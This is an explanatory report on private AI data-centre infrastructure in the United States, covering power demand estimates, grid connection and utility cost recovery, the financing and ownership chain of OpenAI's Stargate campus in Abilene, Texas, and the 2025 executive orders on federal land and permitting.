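# Private firms and AI infrastructure in the United States: data centres, power supply and public-private partnerships

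## How an AI data centre gets land, power, money and permission

An AI data centre is a building, or more often a campus of buildings, full of computers that train artificial intelligence models or run finished models to answer users' requests, which is called inference. Training adjusts a model using large amounts of data and keeps thousands of chips working together for days or months. In the United States, private firms own nearly all of the largest sites. Many belong to hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft that run very large data centres for their own services and for rent. Government seldom builds data centres, but every one depends on it to open. Counties zone the land, states issue pollution permits and regulate electricity prices, federal regulators oversee the wholesale power market, and public bodies sometimes provide land or loans. Disputes about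 a project are usually about who supplied the land, power and capital, who pays if the expected demand never arrives, and who controls the computers once they are running.

The federal government once played a larger part, especially in computing. Private companies have sold most American electricity since the industry began, but in 1933 Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that built dams and power stations and still sells their output. Also in the 1930s, federal loans let farmers' cooperatives build lines where private companies saw no profit. During the Second World War the Authority supplied power to the uranium enrichment works at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, so the federal government generated the power, bought it and owned the plant that used it. In computing, the US Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first general-purpose electronic computers, and for decades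 the nuclear weapons laboratories were leading buyers of the fastest machines. The Department of Energy still owns some of the fastest. One of them, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, draws about 30 MW, while private developers now plan campuses that would draw more than thirty times as much.

### What a gigawatt means

Power is the rate at which a site draws electricity, measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is 1,000 MW, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a site that drew a constant 1 GW for a year (8,760 hours) would use 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). That is about 0.2% of US consumption in 2025, which was a record 4,195 TWh according to federal figures reported in *US Power Use To Beat Record Highs In 2026 And 2027* (Disavino, 2026).

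The phrase "a 1 GW data centre" has at least three meanings, and announcements often leave out which one applies. It may refer to the IT load, the power that reaches the computers. It may refer to total site demand, which adds cooling and electrical losses. Or it may refer to connection capacity, the most that the site has asked the utility to be ready to supply. Engineers relate the first two through power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

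PUE = energy used by the whole facility ÷ energy used by its IT equipment

Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* that overhead takes 9 to 17% of a facility's energy at a PUE of 1.1 to 1.2. At 1.2, a site drawing 1 GW has about 830 MW for computers. One cabinet of Nvidia's recent Vera Rubin system holds 72 of the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most AI work and draws 190 to 230 kW. If these cabinets used all of the computers' share of the power, the site could run about 4,000 of them, or nearly 300,000 GPUs.

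Connection capacity is an even looser guide to electricity use. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a study for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, puts average use at around half of connection capacity, because owners install a lot of spare equipment and need room for maintenance. It adds that the evidence for this figure is thin. If the figure is right, a 1 GW connection means about 4.4 TWh a year, and multiplying announced gigawatts by the 8,760 hours in a year overstates consumption by a factor of two.

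### How much electricity data centres use

Nobody meters the total electricity used by US data centres, so the national figures are estimates. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, only began testing a survey in March 2026. EIA (2026) described it as voluntary, with 196 companies in three regions each reporting on at least one data centre. Smith and colleagues count the servers and AI chips that manufacturers ship, assume a working life and an average power draw for each type, and multiply by a modelled PUE. They estimate that data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of US electricity. For 2025, Crosier, Onghai and Sircar (2026), in *AI for AI*, give a little over 200 TWh, or 4.8%.

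Other figures are much higher. S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* gives 366 TWh for 2025, which would be nearly 9% of national consumption. Some of the gap may arise because Smith and colleagues exclude cryptocurrency mining, though mining would hardly account for 150 TWh. The lower figures were published with more detail about how they were calculated, so "about 5%" seems the safer approximation for now.

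Smith and colleagues' central forecast is that data centres will use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of US electricity, within a range of 521 to 843 TWh. EPRI, the power industry's research institute, forecasts 9 to 17% in *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026). S&P Global forecasts 728 TWh. The research firm BloombergNEF forecasts demand in gigawatts, which makes its figures hard to compare with the others. It expects about 118 GW by 2030 and 207 GW by 2033, according to *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW* (Walton, 2026).

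Some of this spread comes from uncertainty about how people will use the machines. Smith and colleagues raised two assumptions about inference servers, their idle power and how heavily they are used, from 20% to 30% each. Projected consumption in 2030 rose by a fifth, to 782 TWh, with the same number of chips.

Forecasts are distorted more when they are based on developers' requests to utilities. A developer who wants one campus has good reason to request power in several places and build wherever it comes first. Xie, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems*, call this rational risk management, but a planner who treats each request as a separate project will count the same campus several times. Fortune (2025) reported from PJM, the largest of the regional grid operators that run transmission networks and power markets, that developers often will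 not tell a utility about their other requests for competitive reasons. Other requests come from speculators with no financing and no customer. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that a company in Texas could join the queue by filling in an information form.

The consultancy Wood Mackenzie counted 1,066 GW of requests for power nationwide, about seven times the connection capacity that Smith and colleagues' central forecast implies for 2030. It expects utilities and grid operators to commit to 28% of that, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Most Data Center Power Requests May Never Materialize* (2026). Utilities also filter the requests differently. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents the state's household customers, complained of "widely varying standards" among PJM's utilities for including data centres in their forecasts. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs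 the Texas utility commission, said he saw little confidence in the numbers, according to Argus Media's *Texas power sector seeks 'real' load behind AI hype* (2026).

Even inflated forecasts reflect some real growth in demand. Bloomberg Government's *Slow Data Center Hookups Offer US Power Grids Summer Relief* (2026) reported that several grid operators cut their forecasts for summer 2026 because data centres and other big users were connecting more slowly than expected, but that national summer demand was still due to rise by 11 GW in a year. If planners build for data centres that never arrive, somebody has to pay for idle lines and power plants, but if they discount the forecasts too heavily, supply runs short and prices rise for everyone.

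### One project, from land to chips

Suppose a firm wants to build a campus with 1 GW of site demand. The developer finds the land, arranges power and permits, and manages construction. The owner holds title to the buildings, often through a company created only for this project, and carries the debt. The tenant rents the space and power and decides what the computers do. The chip supplier, most often Nvidia, provides the processors, which may belong to the tenant or to an intermediary cloud company rather than the building's owner. A hyperscaler that builds for itself is developer, owner and user. Where separate firms hold these roles, one can fail while the others survive, and the contracts between them determine who bears the loss.

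**Land and zoning.** The developer usually begins by paying a landowner for an option, the right to buy or lease the land later at an agreed price. Xie and colleagues report that Vantage Data Centers' Frontier campus in Texas has 1.4 GW of IT load on 1,200 acres. At that density, the imaginary project needs about 700 acres. A federal agency that offers public land must first review the environmental effects under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). Private land needs this review only if the project involves a federal permit, loan or similar decision.

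The county board or city council then decides whether a data centre can be built there. If the land is zoned for farming or housing, the developer needs a rezoning or a special permit, normally after a public hearing, and the board or council may attach conditions on noise, building height or distance from houses. State law sets the limits of this local power. Electricity regulators have no part in the decision.

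**Power.** Xie and colleagues note that large campuses can arrive within 12 to 24 months, while new power plants and transmission lines typically take three to seven years. This mismatch makes electricity the hardest thing for a developer to secure. The developer applies to the local utility, which in many regions studies the request together with the grid operator. A "large load" is a single user big enough to need special study, and the threshold varies by place. In *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections*, Zahedi, Zamani and Anilkumar (2025) found a threshold of 75 MW at ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, and 50 MW at Dominion, the main utility in Northern Virginia. Some utilities had no fixed threshold.

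The study matters at 1 GW because a sudden loss of so much demand pushes up voltage and frequency and can damage equipment or trip power plants. In July 2024 a fault on a single high-voltage line in Northern Virginia led many data centres to switch to their own backup supply at once, which cut demand on the grid by about 1.5 GW. Mughees and colleagues record a similar event in July 2026 that removed more than 3 GW. Utilities therefore write technical limits into the connection terms. Southern Company lets a large user change its draw by no more than 20 MW a minute, and at that rate the imaginary campus would take at least 50 minutes to go from zero to full power.

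Legal authority over a data centre's grid connection is split between federal and state regulators. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power markets. State utility commissions regulate what utilities charge final customers, which include data centres, even those connected directly to the transmission network. In regions with a grid operator, engineers may therefore study a project under federal rules while the state decides what the data centre pays. Texas is a partial exception because ERCOT's grid lies within the state and mostly outside FERC's jurisdiction. FERC and Texas have both been rewriting their connection rules.

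The developer can also bring its own power plant. Behind-the-meter generation, on the customer's side of the utility meter, serves the campus day to day and can replace all or part of a grid connection. Xie and colleagues warn against confusing it with backup generation, which runs in emergencies and still leaves grid planners to account for the load. The research firm Cleanview found that a third of planned data centres would use behind-the-meter power, mostly from gas, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. Many developers intend the gas plants to be temporary. BloombergNEF doubts in *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) that all of them will be, since a plant already running may be cheaper to keep than to replace. Crosier and colleagues put the wait for a new gas turbine at five to seven years, so this option is not quick.

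**Air and water.** Gas turbines need an air permit, and in most places so do the diesel generators that data centres keep for outages. The state environmental agency or a local air district usually issues the permit under the federal Clean Air Act, and the Environmental Protection Agency oversees the programme. Large new sources of pollution must have the permit before construction starts. The state agency generally also decides whether the site may discharge water. Ohio's agency proposed a blanket permit for data-centre discharges and withdrew it in 2026, largely because of public pressure, according to the Joyce Foundation's *Fresh Coast Data Centers Bi Weekly Update* (2026). State water law governs taking water from a river or aquifer, while the local water utility must agree to supply town water.

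**Money, tenant and chips.** Banks and bond investors lend for construction mainly against the expected rent, so they check closely whether the tenant can pay it. A half-built campus is easy to finance if a rich hyperscaler has signed a long lease. A young AI company with large losses may need a financially stronger firm to guarantee its payments. No public body approves the loan unless it includes public money, but lenders can stop a project by refusing to fund it, just as a county can by refusing permission.

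The chips are installed last and have the shortest useful life. Smith and colleagues assume that AI servers last five years on average, so keeping a building full through a 15-year lease may take three sets of servers, and the tenant has no obligation to install the third.

These stages overlap, and each depends on the others. The tenant will not sign a lease without a date for power, the lender wants the lease and the permits before lending, and the utility wants cash or collateral before it orders a transformer. A developer with a good balance sheet can avoid this deadlock by paying early for things it may never use. In S&P Global (2026), the developer Rowan says it is willing to pay for grid works up front or to post credit.

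### How a utility gets its money back

Most Americans buy electricity from an investor-owned utility with a local monopoly over the wires. Because customers cannot go elsewhere, the state commission sets its prices, and it does so from the utility's costs. Xie and colleagues write the amount that a utility may collect in a year, its revenue requirement, as

revenue requirement = operating expenses + depreciation + (allowed return × rate base) + taxes

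The rate base is what the utility has invested in plant and lines, less the depreciation that customers have already paid. The allowed return covers interest on the utility's debt and profit for its shareholders. Customers also pay the utility's operating expenses, but without a margin, so the utility earns more mainly by building more, and a very large new customer gives it a strong reason to build.

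In a hypothetical case, a utility spends $1 billion on lines and substations for the 1 GW campus, depreciates them evenly over 40 years, and has an allowed return of 7%. In the first year it may collect $25 million in depreciation and $70 million in return, or $95 million before upkeep and taxes. If the campus closes after five years, $875 million is still in the rate base, and the utility still needs about $86 million for the sixth year. The commission can make shareholders absorb some of that if it finds the spending imprudent or the equipment no longer useful. Otherwise, it is paid by ratepayers, the households and businesses that buy power at regulated prices.

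A data centre can shift costs to other customers even if it stays open. Utility commissions group costs into broad categories, such as transmission or generation, and divide each category among classes of customer using measures like each class's share of demand at the yearly peak. Traditional ratemaking does not separate the cost of new equipment from that of old, so households pay part of the cost of an upgrade made for one data centre.

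Data centres can also lower electricity rates. If the grid has spare capacity, a large new customer spreads the same fixed costs over more sales, and everyone's rate falls. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) finds that this happened between 2015 and 2024. It uses instrumental variables to try to rule out the possibility that developers simply chose states where power was going to be cheap anyway. It estimates that data-centre growth lowered the average household's rate by 6% between 2019 and 2024. This is evidence against the assumption that data centres always raise bills, but it comes from years when much of the country still had spare capacity.

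Commissions have several ways to make the customer who causes a cost pay it. They can charge the data centre upfront for its own substation. They can also approve a large-load tariff, which sets separate prices and contract terms for very large users, with a minimum bill owed whether or not the computers run. Xie and colleagues put the usual commitment at 10 to 20 years. In the invented case, a 15-year minimum bill would leave $625 million in the rate base when it expired, unless the customer had agreed to pay off the investment faster than it depreciates on the utility's books.

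None of these tools applies to the wholesale market. In some states the utility owns its power plants and includes their cost in the rate base with its other assets. In Louisiana, for example, the commission approved three gas units for Meta's Hyperion campus, and Meta has agreed by contract to cover their revenue requirement. In much of the Northeast, the mid-Atlantic and Texas, however, plants sell into a competitive market, where a shortage raises the price for every buyer, including households whose utility built nothing for the data centre. This can happen even when the data centre pays for every line and transformer it needs. PJM also has a capacity market, an auction that pays plants to be available in a future year. Data centres were the main cause of its record price increase for 2025/26, according to *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale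 prices* (2026). The study estimates how a 2030 build-out would affect household bills under the weather of five different years, and finds that wholesale prices add more to bills than grid works do.

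## Stargate in Abilene: announced at the White House, financed privately

Abilene, a city of about 130,000 people in West Texas, has a campus of eight AI data centre buildings with a planned site demand of 1.2 GW. One firm owns the land, others own the buildings, another owns the chips, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses them. The campus is the first site of Stargate, OpenAI's programme of very large data centres. Private investors and banks paid for the campus, and they had started before President Donald Trump announced Stargate at the White House. The announcement makes Stargate easy to mistake for a public programme. Even Kirkland & Ellis, a law firm that worked on Abilene's financing, called it a "federal government initiative" in *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025).

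### The announcement and the building site

On 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration, Trump appeared with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, and Larry Ellison of the software and cloud company Oracle. Trump introduced Stargate as a new American company that would invest "$500 billion at least", according to Just Security. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) stated more carefully that the company "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion "immediately". SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX would supply the initial equity, with SoftBank responsible for finance and OpenAI for operations. The partners were still finalising their agreements.

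The developer Crusoe had been building in Abilene since June 2024. Developers first planned the site for cryptocurrency mining, then enlarged their designs after ChatGPT set off the AI boom (O'Brien, 2026, *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*). When Crusoe and its investors announced funding for the first two buildings in October 2024, a single large company had already leased all the space. Data Center Dynamics, citing earlier reports, identified the company as Oracle. The first phase therefore had land, a builder, funding and a tenant by the time of the White House event.

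The company that Trump announced seems to have contributed nothing to the construction. A Crusoe spokesperson told the newsletter Where's Your Ed At that SoftBank "is not and has not been involved" in funding it. Although the newsletter is hostile to OpenAI, the statement came from the builder and deserves more weight than O'Brien's passing description of SoftBank as an investment partner. In February 2026 The Decoder relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the joint venture had hired no staff and was developing no data centres. The partners had quarrelled over who would do what. OpenAI then tried to build its own sites, but lenders would not back a company with heavy losses and an unproven business model. Oracle had a credit record that lenders would accept.

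The name survived as a label for OpenAI's projects in general. In a joint release in September 2025, the three companies called Stargate OpenAI's "overarching AI infrastructure platform" and reported nearly 7 GW of planned capacity and over $400 billion of investment (SoftBank, 2025). They expected to secure the full 10 GW by the end of the year. They reached about 7.5 GW, according to the news aggregator Particle.news (*Stargate AI Buildout Stumbles as Partner Disputes Drag On*). These totals are mostly plans. The research group Epoch AI surveyed seven US sites in April 2026 and found over 9 GW of planned site demand and about 0.6 GW in operation, all of it in Abilene (*OpenAI Stargate*, 2026).

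### Who owes what to whom

OpenAI owns no real estate in Abilene, according to the data-centre directory entry Baxtel's *OpenAI*. It sits at the end of a chain of contracts:

| Firm | Part in Abilene | Source of its income there |
|---|---|---|
| Lancium | Owns the land and hosts the grid connection | Rent for the site |
| Crusoe | Develops and co-owns the buildings | Oracle's rent |
| Blue Owl | Investment firm, co-owns the buildings | Oracle's rent |
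| JPMorgan | Arranged the construction loans | Fees, and interest on what it lends |
| Nvidia | Makes the chips | Sale of the chips |
| Oracle | Leases the buildings for 15 years and owns the chips | OpenAI's payments for computing |
| OpenAI | Uses the computers | Customers and investors |

A $3.4 billion joint venture and a $2.3 billion construction loan financed the first two buildings, according to Kirkland & Ellis. In May 2025 the partners, who include the smaller investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure, enlarged the venture to $15 billion and eight buildings (Crusoe, 2025). The research firm Sacra reports $9.6 billion of debt from JPMorgan and $5 billion of equity from Crusoe and Blue Owl, so lenders supplied about two thirds of the money. This financing did not cover the computers. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the site's capital cost at $31.2 billion. If that covers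 both buildings and equipment, Oracle's part was around $16 billion.

If OpenAI needed only half the computers it ordered, it would bear the first loss, provided its contract requires it to pay for unused capacity. The companies have not published that contract. If OpenAI could not pay, the loss would fall on Oracle, which would still owe rent on eight buildings and own hundreds of thousands of chips that lose value every year. Crusoe and Blue Owl would lose money only if Oracle also stopped paying and they could not find another tenant at the same rent. Their $5 billion would absorb losses before the lenders lost anything. Nvidia would already have been paid for the chips it had sold.

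Oracle is therefore most exposed to a fall in OpenAI's demand, and a mismatch in contract lengths may increase its risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the companies' wider agreement, for up to 4.5 GW at several sites, is worth more than $300 billion over five years. If OpenAI's commitment in Abilene is about as long, Oracle must find a customer for the last ten years of its lease.

At other Stargate sites too, OpenAI gets the use of the buildings while other companies carry most of the debt. The Next Web's *Oracle needed the world’s biggest bond fund* reports that Oracle's data-centre partners in four states raised $72 billion of debt that relies on Oracle's credit. In November 2025, the Financial Times put the combined debt of OpenAI's partners at $96 billion, including $28 billion of loans to Blue Owl and Crusoe and $38 billion still under negotiation (reproduced in Fortune, 2025).

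Oracle has had to raise money to fund its expansion. In the quarter it reported in September 2026, it spent $28.45 billion on capital expenditure, and even with customers' prepayments its free cash flow was about minus $5.4 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. It sold $20 billion of new shares, so its shareholders are paying for part of the expansion through dilution.

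Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, reassured investors that customers were using 97.9% of the company's GPUs, and that GPUs whose contracts had come up for renewal went for 20% more than before, though most were at least four years old. On those figures, Oracle could replace a departing customer today and perhaps make money by doing so. But OpenAI accounts for a large part of the demand that keeps GPUs scarce. If OpenAI needed much less, Oracle would be looking for new customers while prices fell.

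### How much of the campus is running

On 10 September 2026 Magouyrk said that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings and 618 MW of IT load to its customer, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model had been trained at the site. Epoch AI, which tracks the campus through satellite images, official filings and company statements, estimates that the last two buildings started running around 1 November. In photographs, building 8 looked roughly the same in March as building 3 had the previous September, and the estimate assumes that building 3 was running seven months after that. However, Epoch AI's own timeline has building 3 running in late May, after eight months, which would move the estimate for building 8 to late November. Six buildings are certainly in use, and all eight probably were by December 2026.

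The schedule has slipped slightly, though it is still very fast for a campus of this size. In May 2025 Crusoe expected to energise the last six buildings in mid-2026, but by March 2026 it expected to complete them at the end of the year.

The eight buildings have a combined IT load of 824 MW, and the whole site demands 1.2 GW. That is a ratio of nearly 1.5, well above the PUE of 1.1 to 1.2 that Mughees and colleagues use. The gap is probably because PUE is normally a yearly average, while the site needs enough power to cool the chips on the hottest afternoon of a Texas summer. The closed-loop cooling in Abilene also uses extra electricity to save water.

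Most of the electricity comes from the Texas grid. Crusoe also built a gas plant on the site in only 13 months. Its turbines have a combined capacity of 360 MW, according to permit documents that Cleanview examined. Oracle has described the plant as a backup source, but Altman said on a visit in 2025, "We're burning gas to run this data center." The turbines could supply less than a third of the full site demand, so the campus depends on its grid connection.

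### The expansion that Microsoft took over

In September 2025 the Stargate partners announced a further 600 MW of capacity on an adjoining site, but Oracle and OpenAI dropped the expansion in March 2026. They had never finalised the lease, so Crusoe lost a prospective tenant but no existing rent.

The explanations differ. Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) attributed the decision to drawn-out negotiations over financing and to OpenAI's changing needs. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* gives several others. Winter weather had disrupted the liquid cooling and shut several buildings for days. The Information reported that the expansion would have no power for about a year, by which time Nvidia would be selling its next generation of chips, Vera Rubin. Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, said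 only that the company had considered expanding and "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations". Oracle called the press coverage "false and incorrect" and defended the existing buildings and the 4.5 GW agreement, but did not address the lease that reporters had asked about.

Late power, together with newer chips, is the most convincing of these explanations. It explains why OpenAI would refuse this site while signing for others. It also fits Crusoe's announcement on 27 March that Microsoft would take the site, where the first building was due to have power in mid-2027. Financing may have mattered too, since Microsoft can pay for a campus out of its profits, while Oracle was already spending more cash than it earned. The winter outage seems a weak explanation, because OpenAI later accepted more buildings on the same campus.

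Before Microsoft signed, Nvidia tried to choose the tenant, although it did not own the building. Bloomberg reported that Nvidia paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit to hold the space and then approached Meta, to keep out chips made by Nvidia's rival AMD. No deal with Meta followed. Nvidia is also a shareholder in Crusoe, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Partner Crusoe Valued at $10 Billion in New Funding Round* (2025).

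Microsoft's two buildings will have 336 MW of IT load each, according to Crusoe (2026). The 900 MW in Crusoe's headline is the capacity of the power plant beside them. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* puts the cost at $25.5 billion and gives the end of 2027 as the expected completion date for the campus. Crusoe replaced a lost tenant within three weeks of the news, which is some evidence of strong demand in early 2026. But this site was easier to let than a finished building full of five-year-old chips would be, because the land was empty and Microsoft could specify the buildings and chips it wanted.

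### What government contributed

The federal contribution to Abilene was mainly publicity. Trump announced the programme, and Senator Ted Cruz and Representative Jodey Arrington, both Texas Republicans, joined the companies there in September 2025 when they named five more sites, as Axios' *OpenAI announces five new sites for Stargate data center project* (2025) reported. This political backing may reassure investors, but it does not commit the government to anything. The campus stands on private land, and its known financing includes no federal loan, guarantee or shareholding. The clearest case of state money among the companies involved is foreign, with the asset management arm of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, co-leading a $1.38 billion investment in Crusoe.

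State and local government did more of the practical work. Texas issued the air permits for the turbines, and the regulated grid supplies most of the power. Abilene and Taylor County granted property tax relief. Crusoe, the developer, still expects the eight buildings to bring in up to 32% of the city's budgeted property tax revenue for 2025 and up to 25% of the county's. If these upper estimates are even roughly right, the city has a financial interest in the campus staying full, because the site's taxable value would fall if Oracle stopped replacing old chips.

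### The dispute over federal guarantees

*Sam Altman says he doesn’t want the government to bail out OpenAI* (Bort, 2025) reports that by autumn 2025 OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion to data centres and computing, with revenue running at $20 billion a year. On 5 November Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the government could help with "the guarantee that allows the financing to happen" (Tangermann, *Trump Admin Says It’s Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*). According to Common Dreams, she replied "Exactly" when an interviewer asked whether this meant federal support for investment in chips.

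Friar argued that a guarantee would lower the cost of borrowing and let the company borrow more. Lenders charge for the risk that a borrower will default, and if the Treasury takes on that risk, they can accept a lower rate. On a debt of $9.6 billion, like Abilene's, each percentage point off the rate would save $96 million a year. The government might never pay anything, but if the borrower failed, taxpayers would owe the lenders whatever the collateral did not cover. Chips are poor collateral because they age quickly.

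Friar retracted the remarks within hours, writing that OpenAI was not seeking federal support of this kind for its infrastructure commitments and that the choice of words had "muddied the point", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. Altman said the next day that he did not want the government to rescue OpenAI if it failed. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there would be "no federal bailout for AI" and that if one company failed, others would take its place. Sacks did offer help with permits and power to allow fast building "without increasing residential rates for electricity", according to Stocktwits' *No Federal Bailout for AI, Says David Sacks*.

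OpenAI had already asked for a tax credit in a letter of 27 October to the White House science office. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, proposed extending the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, which is for chip factories, to AI data centres, AI servers and grid equipment such as transformers. Lehane (2025) also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees, but for manufacturers of industrial materials and components rather than for data centres. The credit is worth 35% of an investment, and extending it would require Congress to act, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). If it had covered Abilene's full $31.2 billion cost, it would have been worth about $10.9 billion. Unlike a guarantee, a tax credit costs the Treasury money even when the project succeeds.

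Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, took up both requests on 18 November in a letter to Sacks and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the science office. She asked what support they planned for AI companies and whether they had discussed guarantees with OpenAI (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She also accused OpenAI of seeking loan guarantees that could prop up its data centres, which overstates what Lehane had written. Her objection to the tax credit was better supported, since Lehane had asked for data centres to qualify. Sacks's promise of no bailout did not rule out the credit, because a tax credit is a subsidy that companies can receive without being in financial trouble. OpenAI later found a private guarantor in Nvidia, which supported its lease of a planned 10 GW campus in Ohio, as Deutscher reported in August 2026 in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data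 center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*.

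## The 2025 executive orders on federal land and permitting

Two executive orders, which are written instructions from the president to federal agencies, dealt with AI data centres in 2025. Joe Biden signed Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), on 14 January, six days before leaving office. Trump revoked it on 23 July with Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). Trump's order was meant to speed up permits, and he had already signed it when David Sacks offered AI companies help with permits and power that November. Both presidents offered federal land to private builders, but Biden attached a long list of conditions, while Trump attached almost none and extended faster permitting to projects on private land.

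### What each president asked in return

Biden told the Defense and Energy departments to each look for at least three sites where a company could lease land for a "frontier AI data center", meaning one able to train a model about as good as the best of its time. The departments were to choose the companies by the end of June 2025. The companies would own what they built and aim to run it at full capacity by the end of 2027.

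| Subject | Order 14141 (Biden) | Order 14318 (Trump) |
|---|---|---|
| Land covered | Mainly federal sites | Federal and private land |
| Power | New clean supply that matches the data centre's use hour by hour | No condition; gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment can qualify for help |
| Costs | Developer pays for grid works, environmental reviews, decommissioning and market rent, as well as its own buildings | No condition |
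| Labour | Plans for prevailing wages, apprentices and union agreements count in choosing winners | No condition |
| Security | Federal standards for protecting computers and AI models, tests of the models, disclosure of investors | No condition on models or computers; leases on military bases are subject to the bases' security needs |
| Use of the computers | Government access to models for national security; a plan to rent spare capacity to small firms | No condition |
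| Chips | A share made in the United States, or a plan to start using them | No condition |
| Federal finance | Agencies check whether existing loan programmes could help | Commerce Department starts a programme of financial support |

Biden's condition on power was stricter than the usual corporate promise to run on clean energy, which a company can keep by buying enough solar power to equal its yearly consumption, even if it runs on gas every night. Order 14141 required clean power that matched the data centre's use in every hour, came from new sources and could be delivered to the site. Nuclear power counted as clean, but a gas or coal plant counted only if it captured at least 90% of its carbon dioxide.

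The cost condition covered what agencies, utilities and grid operators would spend because of the project. It did not cover increases in wholesale electricity prices, which can add more to household bills than grid works do. The power condition partly addressed this, since a developer that brought as much new supply as it used would have contributed less to a shortage.

Biden's order made high labour standards and prevailing wages only a factor in choosing the winning bidders, so a bidder with a weak labour plan and strong finances could still have won. The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, instead listed them among developers' contractual obligations. The two departments also had to impose the lease conditions only as far as they judged this consistent with their legal powers and with national security or the public interest.

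Under the security conditions, companies on federal sites would have had to protect model weights to federal standards. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Companies would also have had to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, then part of the Commerce Department, to evaluate models developed or run on the sites for national security risks. These conditions did not apply to companies that built on private land. The government's bargaining power therefore depended on how much developers wanted federal sites, and they could find land elsewhere, as they did in Abilene.

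No bidder at an Energy Department site faced these terms, because the department first asked for proposals in September 2025, almost seven weeks after the revocation. Trump's order does not forbid the department from writing similar terms into a lease, and the department has kept some of them. Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm, reported that the department expected projects in Idaho to be viable without direct government funding. Applicants there could also discuss supplying the department with computing power, which Biden would have made closer to an obligation. For Paducah in Kentucky, the Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* made applicants responsible for building, operating and decommissioning their projects and for securing a grid connection. The bidding terms largely keep the principle that developers pay, but not the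 requirement for clean power. The two projects the department has since chosen at its first four sites both start with gas.

### How Order 14318 speeds up a project

Trump's order gives help to a "qualifying project". This can be a data centre with more than 100 MW of new load for AI, or a "covered component" project such as a gas pipeline, a power plant or a chip factory. Either kind qualifies in any one of four ways:

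- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million of capital
- it adds more than 100 MW of electricity demand
- it protects national security
- the secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it

The $500 million test matters little for data centres, because a facility must exceed 100 MW to count as a data centre under the order and so already passes the second test. It would almost certainly pass the first as well, since a site with 100 MW of demand would cost about $2.6 billion at Abilene's prices. The capital threshold mainly brings in component projects, such as a $600 million gas plant, which adds no demand to the grid but qualifies by cost. A cheaper component project can still qualify if one of the four secretaries chooses it.

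Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), before a major decision, a federal agency normally writes an environmental impact statement if significant effects are likely, or a shorter assessment if they are unlikely or uncertain. A categorical exclusion lets the agency skip both for a type of action that it has decided in advance normally has no significant effect, such as laying cable along an existing road. The agency then checks each case only for unusual circumstances. Trump gave agencies ten days to list exclusions that could help qualifying projects, so that other agencies could adopt them, and ordered work on new ones. Biden had ordered much the same for federal sites.

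It is hard to argue that a 1 GW campus with its own gas plant normally has no significant effect. Exclusions seem more likely to help with parts of a project, such as a substation or a fibre-optic line, but courts have objected when agencies split one project into pieces to avoid a review.

NEPA applies only to "major federal actions", and Congress has excluded loans and other aid where the agency lacks enough control over how the recipient uses the money. Under Trump's order, agencies are to presume that they lack substantial control if federal aid is less than 50% of a project's total cost. The developer of a $10 billion campus could then borrow $4.9 billion from the government without the loan itself causing a NEPA review. The statute contains no such percentage, so a court could reject the presumption. A lender with $4.9 billion at stake would also normally want considerable control over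 the spending, which would make the presumption harder to defend. The presumption covers only the funding, so if the campus stood on federal land, the lease would still need a review.

FAST-41 is a programme named after title 41 of the Fixing America's Surface Transportation Act of 2015. It creates a council of the agencies that issue federal permits and has two levels for projects. A "transparency project" gets a public page with its permit schedule on the Permitting Dashboard, a federal website. For a "covered project", the agencies also agree on one coordinated timetable and must account for delays, and opponents have two years to challenge a permit in court instead of the usual six.

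Under Order 14318, an agency identifies a qualifying project to the council. The council's executive director then has 30 days to make it a transparency project, and should move it up to covered status as quickly as possible if it is eligible. The agencies still apply the same environmental laws, but they work in parallel, and the developer can show its lenders a published date. Projects that need several federal permits benefit most. The Abilene campus, on private land with air permits from Texas, would probably have gained little.

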